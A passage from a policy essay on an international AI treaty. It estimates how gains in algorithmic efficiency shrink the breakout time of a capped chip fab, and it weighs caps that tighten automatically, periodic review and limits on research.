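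The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all from Meta, and their full results range from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year, and Scher and colleagues use a figure of three. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year by comparing the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025.

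The table applies these rates to the fab with 2,000 wafers a month.

| Efficiency gain per year | Breakout time after a year, in months | Wafers a month that would restore 22.7 months | Months until breakout takes less than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14.3 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 3 times | 11.6 | 667 | 11 |
| 6 times | 8.8 | 333 | 7 |
| 16 times | 7.0 | 125 | 4 |
| 60 times | 6.3 | 33 | 3 |

MIRI's figures are probably too high for a state that wants to build something new, because they measure how efficiently developers can match what others have already done. But even a twofold gain each year would use up the safety margin in 18 months.

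Progress may also have sped up since these estimates. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict unseen code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so better algorithms can't account for the whole change.

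An agreement might slow algorithmic progress even without banning research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic gains depend heavily on the scale of training. At around 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000. If a treaty kept training runs small, researchers might find it harder to discover methods that work only at large scale. The same study attributes most of the gain to two changes, so progress is likely to be uneven. Treaty drafters therefore can't rely on a steady yearly rate.

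Q also depends on what the state does with its chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without extra chips. It did so in 49 percent of the simulations, with the share ranging from zero when efficiency improved slowest to 85 percent when it improved fastest. If such acceleration is possible, a state might need far fewer chips than a calculation based on training alone suggests.

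### Tighten the cap, review it or restrict research?

The most direct remedy is a cap that tightens automatically. The Iran deal had a version of this for years 11 to 13, when the permitted number of centrifuges would have gone up or down every eight months according to their measured performance. Iran could have had 3,500 IR-4s if each produced 3.6 SWU a year, or 2,500 if each produced 5. The limit would not have fallen below 2,500, so Iran could have gained capacity by making each machine produce more than 5 SWU.

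Chip fabs would have a similar problem because scanners come only in whole units. In the earlier illustration, one scanner could process about 1,100 wafers a month. With Q at 167,000, a state with a single scanner would break out in 11 months, so even a cap of one scanner could not restore the original 22.7 months. Inspectors could slow the scanner by fitting a weaker light source, but the state might later replace that source. Otherwise, several states would have to share one fab.

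Automatic tightening also needs a reliable measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed prediction error as a common measure for AI developers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate. A treaty could tighten its caps whenever the error fell by a set amount, but this would miss some important advances. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same prediction error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after the initial training. Companies would also have a reason to hide their best results if reporting them led to tighter caps.

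Periodic review allows more judgement but may be too slow. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say reviews may need to be more frequent. If Q shrank by a factor of six each year, it would fall to about 4,600 H100-equivalents in three years, and the capped fab could make that many in less than three days once its first chips were ready. The draft also lets inspectors test new AI models to see whether its thresholds need to change, but the list of articles these tests would inform omits Article VI, which covers chip production.

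The United States and China would both have to agree to any tightening. China would have more reason to refuse, because the United States already has many more chips and would depend less on new ones. Negotiators could instead have the caps tighten every year unless both countries agreed that progress had been slow enough to leave them unchanged.

Research limits deal with the cause, and if they worked perfectly, Q would stay at a million. But they would have to work very well, because the capped fab's breakout time drops below a year once efficiency has improved 2.8-fold. If the limits slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, it would reach that point in two and a half years. A single large discovery could have the same effect at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of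 7.2. Another advance of that size would cut the fab's breakout time to 8.3 months, and if a state made the discovery in secret, other governments wouldn't know they had lost their margin.

Any cap meant to last more than a year or two therefore needs limits on research, and frequent reviews in case those limits fail. Astral Codex Ten argues more broadly that governments should plan to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two, because agreements eventually break down and better chips and algorithms may one day let small, easily hidden computers train dangerous AI. In Plan A, the United States and China raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together and use the permitted AI systems to work on safety. That would make good use of the time, but more capable permitted systems could also help a state that withdrew find better algorithms and so need fewer chips.
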